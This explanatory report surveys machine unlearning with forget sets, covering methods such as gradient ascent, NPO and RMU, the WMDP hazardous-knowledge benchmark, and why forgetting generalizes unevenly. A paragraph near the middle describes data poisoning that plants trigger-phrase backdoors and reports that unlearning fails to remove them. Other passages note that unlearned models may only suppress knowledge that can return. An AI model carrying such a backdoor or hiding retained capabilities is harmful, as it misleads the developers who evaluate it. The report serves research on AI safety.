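# The limits of removing AI capabilities with forget datasets

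## What is a forget set, and what is unlearning meant to achieve?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose some of what it learned, such as a person's phone number, the text of a novel, or practical knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous. Developers nearly always specify what to remove with a set of examples, called the *forget set*.

Unlearning research grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, and many researchers interpret that right as covering models trained on the data. Scrapping a whole model because of one request would be extreme, and retraining it after every request would cost too much, so researchers looked for cheaper ways to remove one person's data. The aim widened with language models. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't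 Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how policymakers and developers came to invoke unlearning for copyright and safety as well, where the worry is mostly about what a model can produce.

### How a language model stores what it learned

A language model computes a probability for every possible next *token*, meaning a word or a fragment of one, given the text so far. It does this using its *weights*, which are often billions of numbers. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent. The training software runs text through the model and computes the *loss*, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. After enough repetitions, the weights jointly encode grammar, facts and skills. There is no reason to expect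 any single weight to encode a single fact, because training on one sentence about Paris shifts many weights, and many other sentences shift those same weights.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this storage by training GPT-type models on random data, which has no patterns to generalize from. They found that the models hold about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, the largest model they trained, with 1.5 billion weights, has room for roughly 675 megabytes.

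Researchers can also roughly locate some of a model's factual knowledge. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) found that disabling a model's MLP layers, which transform each token's representation separately, impaired its recall of facts about 100 entities more than disabling its attention layers, which move information between tokens.

Knowing roughly where a model stores a fact doesn't let someone delete it like a record in a database. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), researchers searched a small model of 67 million weights for the components behind particular facts and removed them. Accuracy on those facts fell from 0.90 only to between 0.66 and 0.70 before accuracy on neighboring facts about films also began to fall. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can treat the training data as a database, find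 and delete a document, and train a new model on the rest, but that nobody has an equivalent operation for an existing model's weights.

### The forget set, the retain set and the usual objective

Most methods therefore train the model further on two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what to remove, while the *retain set* contains examples of what the model must still be able to do, to limit *collateral damage*, the loss of knowledge or skill that the developer meant to keep. In formal definitions, the retain set is all the training data outside the forget set. In practice, it is usually a small sample, and sometimes text on unrelated subjects.

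When the aim is to remove an ability, the *target capability* is the whole ability that should disappear, and the forget set is a sample of it. *Coverage* is how much of the target capability the forget set represents. A thousand virology papers cover part of what a model might tell somebody who wanted to build a pathogen, but it is rarely obvious how much.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the usual objective as a sum, which further training then makes as small as it can:

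total loss = (average forgetting loss on the forget set) + λ × (average retention loss on the retain set)

The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily collateral damage counts. The retention loss is typically the ordinary training loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to an example's response, given its prompt. This loss is small when the model still predicts the retained text well. An alternative penalizes any difference between the new model's predictions on the retain set and the old model's. Methods differ most in the forgetting loss.

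### Four families of method

Gradient ascent reverses the direction of training. Its forgetting loss is log *p*, so every step makes the forget examples less probable. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, were the first to apply it to particular token sequences in language models. They took 200-token passages that are easy to extract, and counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than average text from outside its training data. General ability mostly survived in the larger models, although forgetting many passages at once did more harm than forgetting them in successive batches. However, log *p* has no lower bound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that an example the model has already forgotten can keep changing the weights as much as before,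 until the model produces gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse. Gradient difference, a variant that adds the retention term to gradient ascent, limits the damage.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is the remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed. It borrows from preference tuning, in which developers train a chatbot on pairs of answers after people have marked one of each pair as better. NPO treats every forget example as the worse answer in a pair that has no better one. With *p*₀ for the probability before unlearning and β for a positive constant, its forgetting loss is

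(2/β) × log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β)

The NPO loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2*p*^β / (*p*^β + *p*₀^β), a factor that equals 1 at the start and shrinks toward 0 as *p* drops, so each example affects training less as the model forgets it. As β approaches 0, the factor stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. SimNPO, a variant from Fan and colleagues, drops the comparison with *p*₀ and adjusts for response length instead. They had noticed that distance from the original model is a poor guide to how much forgetting an example still needs. NPO did worse on short responses and on strongly memorized ones, while giving too much weight to examples that were already easy to unlearn.

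*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which works on *activations*, the intermediate numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. For each token of the forget set, the forgetting loss is the squared distance between the activations at one chosen layer and a scaled-up, fixed random vector. For each token of the retain set, the retention loss is the squared distance between the activations at that layer and those of the original model. The training changes weights in just three layers and turns the activations for forget-set text into oversized noise that is hard for later layers to process. Li and colleagues took their forget sets from biology papers and from documents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used Wikipedia text as their retain set. A retain set closer to the subject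 worked less well because it tended to reteach the model what the forget set was removing.

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-2 on toxic comments, then subtracted the original weights from the copy's weights to get a "task vector". They subtracted a multiple of this vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Later tests found the method less effective. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), plain subtraction did little to reduce toxicity in Llama-2-7B, a newer and larger model, because the vector also contained components that other tasks share. When Fan and colleagues tried the method on news articles, the model reproduced the articles more closely than before, and its score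 for verbatim overlap rose from 58 to 77.

### Data deletion and the retrained reference

Specialists disagree about what unlearning methods are for. *SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), lists gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors as methods intended to remove knowledge, and RMU as one intended to suppress it. *Position*, by Yoon, Jun and No (2026), places gradient ascent and NPO under suppression. The two papers classify the same methods differently because *SoK* sorts them by their designers' intention and *Position* by what they guarantee. The word "unlearning" covers both removal and suppression, which require quite different guarantees.

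One goal is data deletion: removing the influence of particular training examples. Its standard is the *retrained reference*, a model that developers train from scratch on everything except the forget set. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the data, so the same data can yield many different models, some likelier than others. Yoon and colleagues accordingly state the definitions in terms of probability distributions over models:

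- Unlearning is *exact* if the distribution of models it produces is identical to the distribution that retraining without the forget set would produce.
- Unlearning is *approximate* if the distance between those two distributions stays within a stated tolerance, under a stated measure of distance.

A popular measure comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. It requires, for every set *S* of possible outcomes, that

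Pr[unlearned model in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in *S*] + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier with one model than with the other.

Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models, and in practice tests compare behavior. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of questions about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers train one model on all the authors and a reference model on all but, say, 5% of them. They then unlearn that 5% from the first model and run a statistical test on the probabilities the two models give to right and wrong answers. The score is a p-value, so a score near 1 means the test found little difference between the models. In the experiments of Fan and colleagues, the unlearning methods NPO and SimNPO scored 0.79 and 0.99. A third method, gradient ascent, scored practically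 zero, and it also reduced the model's score for general usefulness from 0.62 to practically zero.

The retrained reference can still answer some questions about the subject. On the news articles that Fan and colleagues used, the original model scored 63 on questions about the content it was supposed to forget, the retrained reference scored 33, and gradient ascent reduced the score to 0. By the standard of data deletion, the correct score is 33, so gradient ascent failed. Yoon and colleagues note that the same facts often appear elsewhere in the training data, where the model may legitimately learn them. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image generator retrained after its developers remove every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man they can identify. Photographs of people in Halloween costumes may remain, so the new model may still draw something very like him.

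### Capability removal and the WMDP benchmark

The other goal is capability removal, which succeeds if the model no longer has the capability. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) define this goal in terms of a corpus of examples. The updated system should neither exhibit nor retain the knowledge or behavior that the corpus demonstrates, and its performance on unrelated tasks should not change. Comparing the system with a retrained model is not much help here. If a developer wants a model to be useless for building weapons, matching a retrained model is not enough, because the retrained model could be just as useful for building them.

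WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the best-known test of this kind. Li and colleagues built it from 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing questions about the most dangerous knowledge would spread that knowledge, so the experts who wrote the test asked about precursors, neighboring topics and components instead. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. Unlearning succeeds if accuracy falls close to 25%, the rate of guessing, while results stay steady on general tests such as MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but they don't take a high score as proof of danger, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

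The method under test receives a forget set of related documents, not the test questions. Li and colleagues aim to use these limited samples to remove a whole distribution of hazardous knowledge. With RMU, the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Its average MMLU score fell by only one point, but accuracy dropped sharply on the MMLU topics closest to the target, virology and computer security.

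A model that fails such questions may have lost the information, or it may still hold the information in its weights without showing it, which is called *suppression*. Li and colleagues themselves suspected that RMU, which alters so few layers, may obscure knowledge more than remove it. Ordinary training can also leave a model unable to answer questions about information it retains. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained facts into a model one after another until it could no longer answer questions about some of the earlier ones. When they had taught the facts by repeating a statement, the forgotten ones kept about 69% of the log-probability gain from their original training. Tests of unlearning often miss this difference. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for data deletion, but common usage applies it to both goals.

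### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the examples in a particular dataset. Work on unlearning involves three datasets, so the term is unclear unless researchers say which one they mean.

The forget set may be a dataset that the model was trained on. Suppose a developer trained a model on worked solutions to math problems without permission and must now make the model unlearn them. Yoon and colleagues recommend testing such a model on math problems unlike those in the dataset, to see whether it has also lost the general skill that the solutions taught. This report is mainly about what happens to the part of a target capability that the forget set does not resemble.

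Forget examples may themselves be unusual compared with the rest of the training data. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, trained a translation model on English and German sentence pairs, then used gradient ascent to unlearn some examples. Unlearning unusual examples took more steps but barely changed translation quality, while unlearning ordinary sentence pairs quickly reduced it. A model retrained without those few ordinary pairs would translate about as well as before, so the loss of quality comes from gradient ascent and isn't necessary for deletion.

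Finally, "out-of-distribution" may mean outside the work that a model is supposed to do. A hospital that uses a language model to summarize patient notes could regard everything the model knows about malware as out-of-distribution, even though text about malware may have been common in the training data and the hospital may have no forget set for it.

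## Why can most methods remove only what a dataset captures?

Gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and task vectors work in quite different ways, but a developer tells all of them what to remove by supplying text. This causes trouble when the target capability is larger than the text, as it usually is. The argument goes like this:

1. The method computes every change from the supplied examples and the current weights. It has no other description of the target.
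2. A large model has so many weights that a huge number of different settings give the same results on those examples.
3. All of those settings have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine what the model will do with any other input.
4. The rest of the target capability therefore disappears only if forgetting generalizes to it, and the developer has no direct control over whether it does.

A forget set may remove more than it contains, because forgetting can spread, just as learning does. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) notes that filtering the training data works only if developers find nearly all the examples behind a capability, whereas methods that change a trained model can often work with a small but accurate sample. These methods then depend on the forgetting to generalize beyond that sample. Siddiqui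 and colleagues add that trying to remove a whole behavior from a few demonstrations makes success hard to define and test.

Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, showed that the loss does little to determine which model unlearning should produce when a model has more weights than it needs to fit its data. If such a model fits all its training data perfectly, it also fits the retain set perfectly, so its retention loss is already as low as possible before unlearning begins. The gradients of the loss are zero on both the retain and forget sets. A method that only adds scaled versions of those gradients to the weights therefore leaves the model unchanged, apart from any random noise the method adds. This is an extreme case, because language models seldom fit their training text that closely. Block and colleagues had to add a criterion to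 define a single right result, and they chose the simplest model that fits the retained data, for example the one with the smallest weights.

### An exact example with three weights

A very small model shows both ways in which this can go wrong. Let the input x be a list of three numbers, and let the output be

f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

If the output f(x) measures the strength of some ability on input x, unlearning should bring it to zero. With a forgetting loss of ½ f(x)², one step of gradient descent changes the weights w by −η f(x) x, where η is the step size. This change is a multiple of the forget input x. So however many steps and forget inputs are used, the total change to w lies in the *span* of those inputs, which is the set of all their linear combinations. The output doesn't change for any input at right angles to all of them.

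If training starts from w = (2, 2, 2) and the forget set contains only the input (1, 0, 0), training lowers w₁ to 0 and ends at w = (0, 2, 2). Any weights of the form (0, a, b) would also have zero forgetting loss, so training ends at a = b = 2 only because those two weights started at 2.

Now suppose the target capability also includes the inputs (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which the developer didn't think of, and the developer wants to keep the output on (0.8, 0, 0.6). The table gives the outputs before training and after training on each of three sets of examples.

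| Input | Aim | Before | Forget (1, 0, 0) | Forget (1, 0, 0), retain (0.8, 0, 0.6) | Forget all three targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | remove | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | remove | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | remove | 2 | 2 | 4.67 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0, 0.6) | keep | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0 |

Training on the one forget example leaves the output on (0, 0, 1) unchanged and removes less than half of the output on (0.6, 0.8, 0), so it misses both targets. It also removes more than half of the output that the developer wanted to keep, which is collateral damage. All four inputs have length 1, so each output falls by twice the input's dot product with (1, 0, 0), which measures how much the two inputs overlap. This overlap doesn't depend on whether the developer considers an input harmful.

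Adding (0.8, 0, 0.6) to the retain set restores its output, but only because w₃ rises to 4.67 to make up for the loss of w₁. This increase more than doubles the output on (0, 0, 1), a target that the forget set missed.

Another fix is to find the missing targets and add them to the forget set. All three targets then go to zero, but only w = (0, 0, 0) achieves that, so the output to be kept also goes to zero. No choice of weights could avoid this, because (0.8, 0, 0.6) is a combination of two of the targets. The forget set is now complete, but the model is too simple to represent the distinction the developer cares about. A larger model may be able to represent it, but training is not guaranteed to find such a solution.

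The example also shows that removing a capability is different from deleting data. The retrained reference, a model that starts from zero weights and trains only on (0.8, 0, 0.6), ends at w = (2.24, 0, 1.68). Its output on the forget input (1, 0, 0) is 2.24, higher than the original 2, so perfect deletion would leave the ability slightly stronger on that input.

### From three weights to billions

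With three weights, anyone can calculate the overlaps in advance. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about chatbots that refuse harmless requests, sets out the counterpart for neural networks. After one small training step on an example (x, y), the change in the model's log-probabilities on another input x′ is approximately

−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

Here G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw scores for the possible tokens, and A converts changes in those scores into changes in log-probabilities. K, the *neural tangent kernel*, is the overlap, computed by multiplying the gradients of the scores on x′ and on x weight by weight and adding up the products. In the linear model, the gradient of the output is the input, so K is the dot product x′·x.

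In a deep network, the gradients depend on the current weights, so their overlaps change during training. Texts on the same subject may also have gradients that overlap little. For example, the gradients for an English and a Thai description of the same laboratory procedure could overlap less than those for two unrelated multiple-choice questions with the same layout. A developer can compute K for any two passages, but this is little help with passages that nobody has thought of, so researchers have to measure how far forgetting spreads.

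Even with the same examples and amount of training, the result can depend on the order of the examples. In *Controlling Path Dependence in Gradient Ascent Unlearning through Forget-Set Ordering*, Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni (2026) applied gradient ascent to the same forget examples in different orders and got markedly different balances between forgetting and retention. In experiments on two collections of small images, *On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning* found that certain orderings consistently led to one extreme or another, while random orderings gave widely varying results.

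Gradient ascent also does not specify what the model should produce instead of the unlearned answer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of one answer also moves probability from other unlikely answers to those that were already likely. A model that unlearns one dangerous recipe this way might therefore produce another that was already likely.

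### When the forget set and the retain set resemble each other

The correct result of deleting data is the model that retraining without it would produce, but a forget set may not contain enough information to find that model. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) proved this in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* for methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set. For example, suppose a program learns a cutoff on a number line by storing the smallest positive example in its training data. One training set has positive examples at 3, 4 and 10, and another has them at 3, 9 and 10, so both produce a cutoff of 3. Deleting the example at 3 should change the cutoff to 4 in the first case and 9 in the second. The unlearning method receives the same model and the same forget set both times, so it cannot be right in both cases.

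The unlearning method must get the missing information either from the model or from some of the retained data. For cutoffs like these, Radić and colleagues show that a model that supports deleting up to m examples must store an amount of information about its training data that grows at least in proportion to m, whereas ordinary training stores a single point.

A retain set doesn't always solve the problem, however. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, trace many failures of gradient ascent to the fact that forget and retain sets are statistically dependent. Suppose the people who ask for deletion are a random sample of a company's users. Their data looks like everyone else's, so a model retrained without it should do about as well on their data as on new data. For a random forget set of n examples, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that the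 retrained reference satisfies

Pr(|test accuracy − forget-set accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 1,000 examples, the probability of a gap of at least five percentage points is below 1.4%. A method that drives accuracy on the forget set toward zero therefore moves away from the retrained reference, and tends to lower accuracy on everything else too.

Their next case is logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight for each feature of the input. They compared the original model and the retrained model with the result of *descent-ascent*, their term for gradient difference, which subtracts the forget-set loss from the retain-set loss. To make the problem solvable, they used an exponential loss and added a penalty of strength c on large weights. In their simplest version, each example has one feature, which always points to the correct label. Each weight w then satisfies w·eʷ = s/c,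 where s depends on the model:

- for the original model, s is the share of all training examples that have the feature;
- for the retrained model, s is the share of the retain set that has it;
- for descent-ascent, s is the share of the retain set that has it minus the share of the forget set that has it.

Suppose 475 of 1,000 training examples have a certain feature, and someone asks to delete 100 examples, 25 of which have it. The deletion raises the feature's share of the data from 47.5% to 50%. With c = 0.1, retraining raises the weight from 1.30 to 1.33. For descent-ascent, s is 50% minus 25%, and the weight falls to 0.96. Every step toward that solution moves the model further from the retrained one, so even stopping early is worse than leaving the model unchanged.

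This reversal happens when the feature is rarer in the forget set than in the retain set. When it is more common in the forget set, retraining also lowers the weight, so descent-ascent starts in the right direction but then lowers the weight too far. The developer would have to stop it at the right moment, which is hard to identify without the retrained model.

Further training on the retain set can't always repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues constructed a case with 14 training points in four clusters along a curve: five negative, four positive, one negative and four positive. The best classifier of the kind they used misclassifies only the lone negative point. If two points from the last cluster are deleted, retraining keeps the same boundary and still gets only that point wrong. In descent-ascent, the two deleted points cancel the two that remain at the same spot, as if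 the cluster were empty. The best boundary then gets the other ten points right but both remaining points in the last cluster wrong. This boundary is also a local minimum, meaning that every small change to the weights makes the loss worse, so further training on the retain set may leave the model stuck there.

Their experiments on real networks gave similar results. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most runs of gradient ascent, with or without steps on the retain set, either barely changed the model or broke it. On one forget set, some runs succeeded without breaking the model, but they used about a quarter as much compute as full retraining to delete 0.2% of the data.

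*On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler task. The training data pairs every color with every shape exactly once, and each request deletes one pair. After a request to delete "red circle", the model should still have the red triangle and the blue circle. Of the 20 methods compared, only retraining from scratch handled every such request.

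These results are mainly about deletion, and *Ascent Fails to Forget* criticizes methods that deliberately worsen results on the forget set. A developer who is trying to remove a dangerous ability wants a low score on that set. But the overlap between the forget set and the data to be retained still matters, because a paper on making a virus more transmissible shares much of its vocabulary and reasoning with a paper on vaccines, so gradient ascent on the first can undo gradient descent on the second.

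### From traceable data points to whole abilities

A deletion request starts from a definite list of examples. Barez and colleagues describe how targets become harder to trace to training data as they become more general. Removing the effect of specific data points is relatively straightforward, but general knowledge is harder to remove because many documents contribute to it. Some knowledge is safe or dangerous depending on who has it. For example, the details of a software vulnerability help a security team fix it and an attacker exploit it. The hardest targets are abilities that arise when a model combines basic skills, such as problem-solving that comes from language understanding and reasoning. There may be no particular training examples responsible for such an ability.

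Deciding what belongs in a forget set is difficult even for a single fact. For "Paris is the capital of France", the set would contain that sentence, some paraphrases and some questions with the answer "Paris". Yoon and colleagues ask whether the model should also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The scope is also unclear when the target is a person. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. Unlearning the sentences about Paris may also weaken other knowledge the model learned from them, such as that Paris is a city in France and how people ask about capitals.

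Some facts have no examples to collect for a forget dataset, because no training document contained them and the model inferred them from other information. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization that funds AI safety research, has invited researchers to apply unlearning to such facts.

A developer can build a forget set for a hazardous domain such as virology from papers, protocols and exam questions. But most of what a virology paper teaches is ordinary biology and scientific English, which the developer wants to keep. As expected from such a forget set, RMU sharply lowers scores on the virology questions in MMLU. The developer must also choose where the domain ends. For bomb-making, Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model should withhold only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry that is broadly relevant to them. If the forget set covers only the instructions, the model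 keeps the chemistry and may be able to rebuild the instructions from it. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs* gives the example of a model that learns to advise on cyberattacks or biological weapons from individually innocuous textbooks.

Examples of arithmetic are easy to produce, but no dataset can contain them all. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers to add, and about 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits. Word problems, invoices and computer code also call for the same skill. If forgetting stays close to the examples, a model may fail at "347 + 589 =" and still add the two numbers correctly in a story about apples. If forgetting spreads further, it may affect other things a model learns from written sums, such as what digits mean and how to follow a procedure step by step. The model might then become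 worse at reading tables or telling which of two dates is earlier.

Persuasion and deception are hard to define by example. "This car has never been in an accident" can be a lie from one seller and the truth from another. If the same sentence appears in the same context in both the forget set and the retain set, gradient ascent on one copy cancels gradient descent on the other. A developer could instead collect obvious scams and manipulative speeches, but these would also teach ordinary argument and how people form beliefs, which a model needs to explain a difficult idea or warn somebody about fraud. A forget set of scams would also miss most persuasion, since a good public-health leaflet and a manipulative advertisement can use the same techniques.

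A developer is therefore unlikely to specify such a target correctly on the first attempt. Barez and colleagues expect developers to revise it repeatedly as new forms of a harmful capability are discovered. They compare this to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for good behavior and often have to rewrite the reward after the system exploits a loophole in it. Most current unlearning methods, however, work from a fixed set of examples.

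### Policy-defined targets and derived capabilities

Yoon and colleagues call targets such as "bomb-making" or "Stephen King" *policy-defined* because somebody has to decide what the model should and shouldn't do, and the training data can't settle that. They grant that this makes a precise forget set hard to write but don't consider it the main problem. Even with an excellent set of examples, the developer would still be judging the model by a rule about its behavior, whereas the standard for a deletion request is a reference model retrained without the deleted data.

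Deletion can still involve whole abilities. Yoon and colleagues use *derived capability* to mean an ability that plausibly results from training on the forget set, perhaps in combination with other data, and that extends beyond the exact examples. Examples include skill at solving math problems, if a model learned it from worked solutions, and a habit of writing in a certain style.

Their main case is the one in which a developer trains a model, without permission, on worked solutions to math problems. In their version, a competitor's model wrote the solutions, and the competitor's terms forbid such use. Suppose the developer's model solved 40% of new math problems before this training and 60% after it. The developer could train it to refuse every question in the forbidden dataset. A test on those questions would then show complete forgetting, but the model would still solve 60% of new problems.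 To meet the standard of deletion, the score on new problems would have to fall back to about 40%.

Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that this can be uncomfortable. If the forbidden data made a model better at something useful, genuine unlearning must remove whatever part of that improvement a model retrained without the data would lack. A method that keeps the improvement may be a good way to control the model's outputs, but they would not call it unlearning.

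In data poisoning, an attacker plants corrupted examples in the training data so that the model later misbehaves, for instance whenever it encounters a secret trigger phrase. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several practical unlearning methods on models trained on poisoned data. The forget set consisted entirely of the poisoned examples, yet the methods failed to remove the effects across several types of attack. Collecting more data may therefore not solve the problem. Even when a forget set contains the examples that caused a behavior, a method can change how the model responds to them without removing the behavior.

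Some researchers would count policy-driven removal as unlearning, since it serves real needs and often requires no access to the training data. Yoon and colleagues agree that the work is valuable, but object to using one word for two different promises. Others argue that it is enough for a model not to answer, because a phone number nobody can extract does no harm. Yoon and colleagues accept this argument when the only goal is to control outputs. The argument fails when the information returns after further training, or when a derived capability shows up in answers to questions nobody thought to block.

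A more practical objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model for every request. Yoon and colleagues reply that the cost of retraining doesn't change the goal. They say researchers can use a substitute for the retrained reference and state its limits. The substitute might be a smaller model that they can afford to retrain, or the last version of the model saved before it was trained on the disputed data. Yoon and colleagues also accept "unlearning" as a general term if researchers add qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" and give a definite guarantee for each.

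The remaining objection is that a retrained model may be the wrong thing to imitate. It still knows whatever other documents repeat, and it may invent answers to questions whose evidence was removed. Yoon and colleagues reply that deletion doesn't guarantee silence or accuracy, and that anyone who wants the model to stay silent regardless is asking for a policy. This reply is consistent, but it offers little to a developer who wants a model to be unable to explain bomb-making, wherever it learned to do so. That developer can rely only on a policy and the examples of it that people manage to write down.

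## Does forgetting spread to inputs outside the forget set?

Forgetting often spreads beyond the forget set, but unevenly, and sometimes it misses the target while damaging an ability nobody meant to remove. The forgetting loss doesn't determine what a model does with other inputs, so researchers have to unlearn one set of examples and then test the model on inputs that belong to the same target but differ in content, wording, format or language.

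### Forgetting skills with random answers

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, were among the first to test directly whether forgetting a skill spreads beyond the forget set. They converted 21 standard tests of commonsense, science, reading, mathematics, grammar and other abilities into two-choice questions, each pairing the right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one. For each test, they trained Llama-2-7B, an open model, on up to 1,000 questions with the right answers, then on the same questions with answers picked at random. If the forgetting generalizes, the model should guess on new questions from the same test and get about half of them right.

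The *forget gap* is the accuracy that remains above guessing:

forget gap = accuracy after forgetting − ½

On ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, the model still got 86% of new questions right, so the gap is 0.86 − 0.50 = 0.36. The *forget ratio* compares what the model lost with the most it could have lost:

forget ratio = (accuracy before forgetting − accuracy after) / (accuracy before forgetting − ½)

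Suppose a model scores 55% after forgetting. If it scored 95% before, the ratio is 0.40/0.45, or 0.89, and forgetting is nearly complete. If it scored only 56% before, the ratio is 0.01/0.06, or 0.17, and hardly anything has changed.

Forgetting spread much further on some datasets than on others. On RTE and CB, which test whether one sentence follows from another (a task called *entailment*), accuracy on new questions fell to 50%. It stayed at 69% on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations, and at 76% on SciQ, a set of science questions. Where forgetting spread least, the model gave near-random answers to the questions it had trained on but still answered very similar ones correctly. The type of task doesn't fully explain these differences. Accuracy stayed at 79% on MultiNLI and 97% on WNLI, which also test entailment, and fell to 50% on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science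 questions.

Using more forget examples didn't reliably increase forgetting. Zhang and colleagues list results for 19 of the tasks with 100 and with 1,000 forget examples, and accuracy after forgetting averaged 69% with 100 and 65% with 1,000. The larger sets lowered accuracy from 77% to 50% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but barely changed it on ARC Easy and raised it from 61% to 79% on MultiNLI. The pattern was much the same when the training answers were always wrong instead of random, and in two other models.

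When a model was trained on random answers to one task and tested on another, how much it forgot depended mostly on the test task and much less on the task in the forget set. After training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions correctly but began to guess on entailment, so a developer trying to remove scientific knowledge this way would have failed and damaged a different ability. On many tasks, performance fell more after training on random answers to a different task than after training on random answers to the same task.

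Difficulty did not predict which tasks the model would forget, but two other properties weakly did. Forgetting spread further when the model had been less confident in the right answers, and when its activations for the different questions in a task were similar. Neither property predicted which individual questions the model would forget. Zhang and colleagues interpret varied activations as a sign of a broad task. If that is right and the pattern holds for other methods, forgetting will spread least in broad abilities, where developers most need it to spread.

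Even where forgetting spread to the whole task, the training suppressed the skill rather than removing it. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from a model's activations, did about as well after forgetting as before. Training on random answers is also a fairly crude method, and Zhang, Choshen and Andreas didn't try NPO or RMU. Most newer studies do test such methods, but on facts rather than skills, because it is easier to write several questions about one fact than to sample everything a skill covers.

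### Why forgetting and retaining are different problems

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that unlearning requires two opposite kinds of generalization. The model must not reveal a small set of facts however anyone asks for them, but it must keep everything else it knows, which nobody can list. It has *under-forgotten* if it reveals a target fact when someone rewords the question, and *over-forgotten* if it loses neighboring facts. The retain set marks where forgetting should stop, but it can't do this clearly unless it includes facts close to the target.

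The SUITE dataset is meant to mark that boundary for four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic. An indirect question leaves out the name, so the model has to reason in more than one step, such as first working out which disaster happened in January 1986. The forget set contains only direct and reverse questions; indirect ones are kept for the test. Every question has 15 variants, and different language models wrote the training and test variants. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of the variants elicits it from the model.

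The retain questions come in 16 levels of closeness to the topic. Questions at the closest level are about the space shuttle Challenger, such as the year of its first flight, and later levels cover other shuttles, other accidents and other space missions. The five most distant levels appear only in the test. Some retain questions have the same form as a forget question ("How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?"), and others share a word with it, such as a question about the depth of Challenger Deep, a point on the ocean floor.

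Peleg and colleagues also propose an unlearning method, JensUn++, which trains the model to refuse in natural language. Both of its losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, from zero when they are identical to a maximum of log 2. On forget questions, the loss compares the model's predictions with a fixed refusal, such as saying that it cannot verify the information. On retain questions, it compares them with the original model's predictions. The first token of each answer gets half the weight because an error there affects the rest of the answer. In some forget examples, the refusal follows the first few tokens of the true answer, which teaches the model to stop and refuse even after it has begun to reveal the fact.

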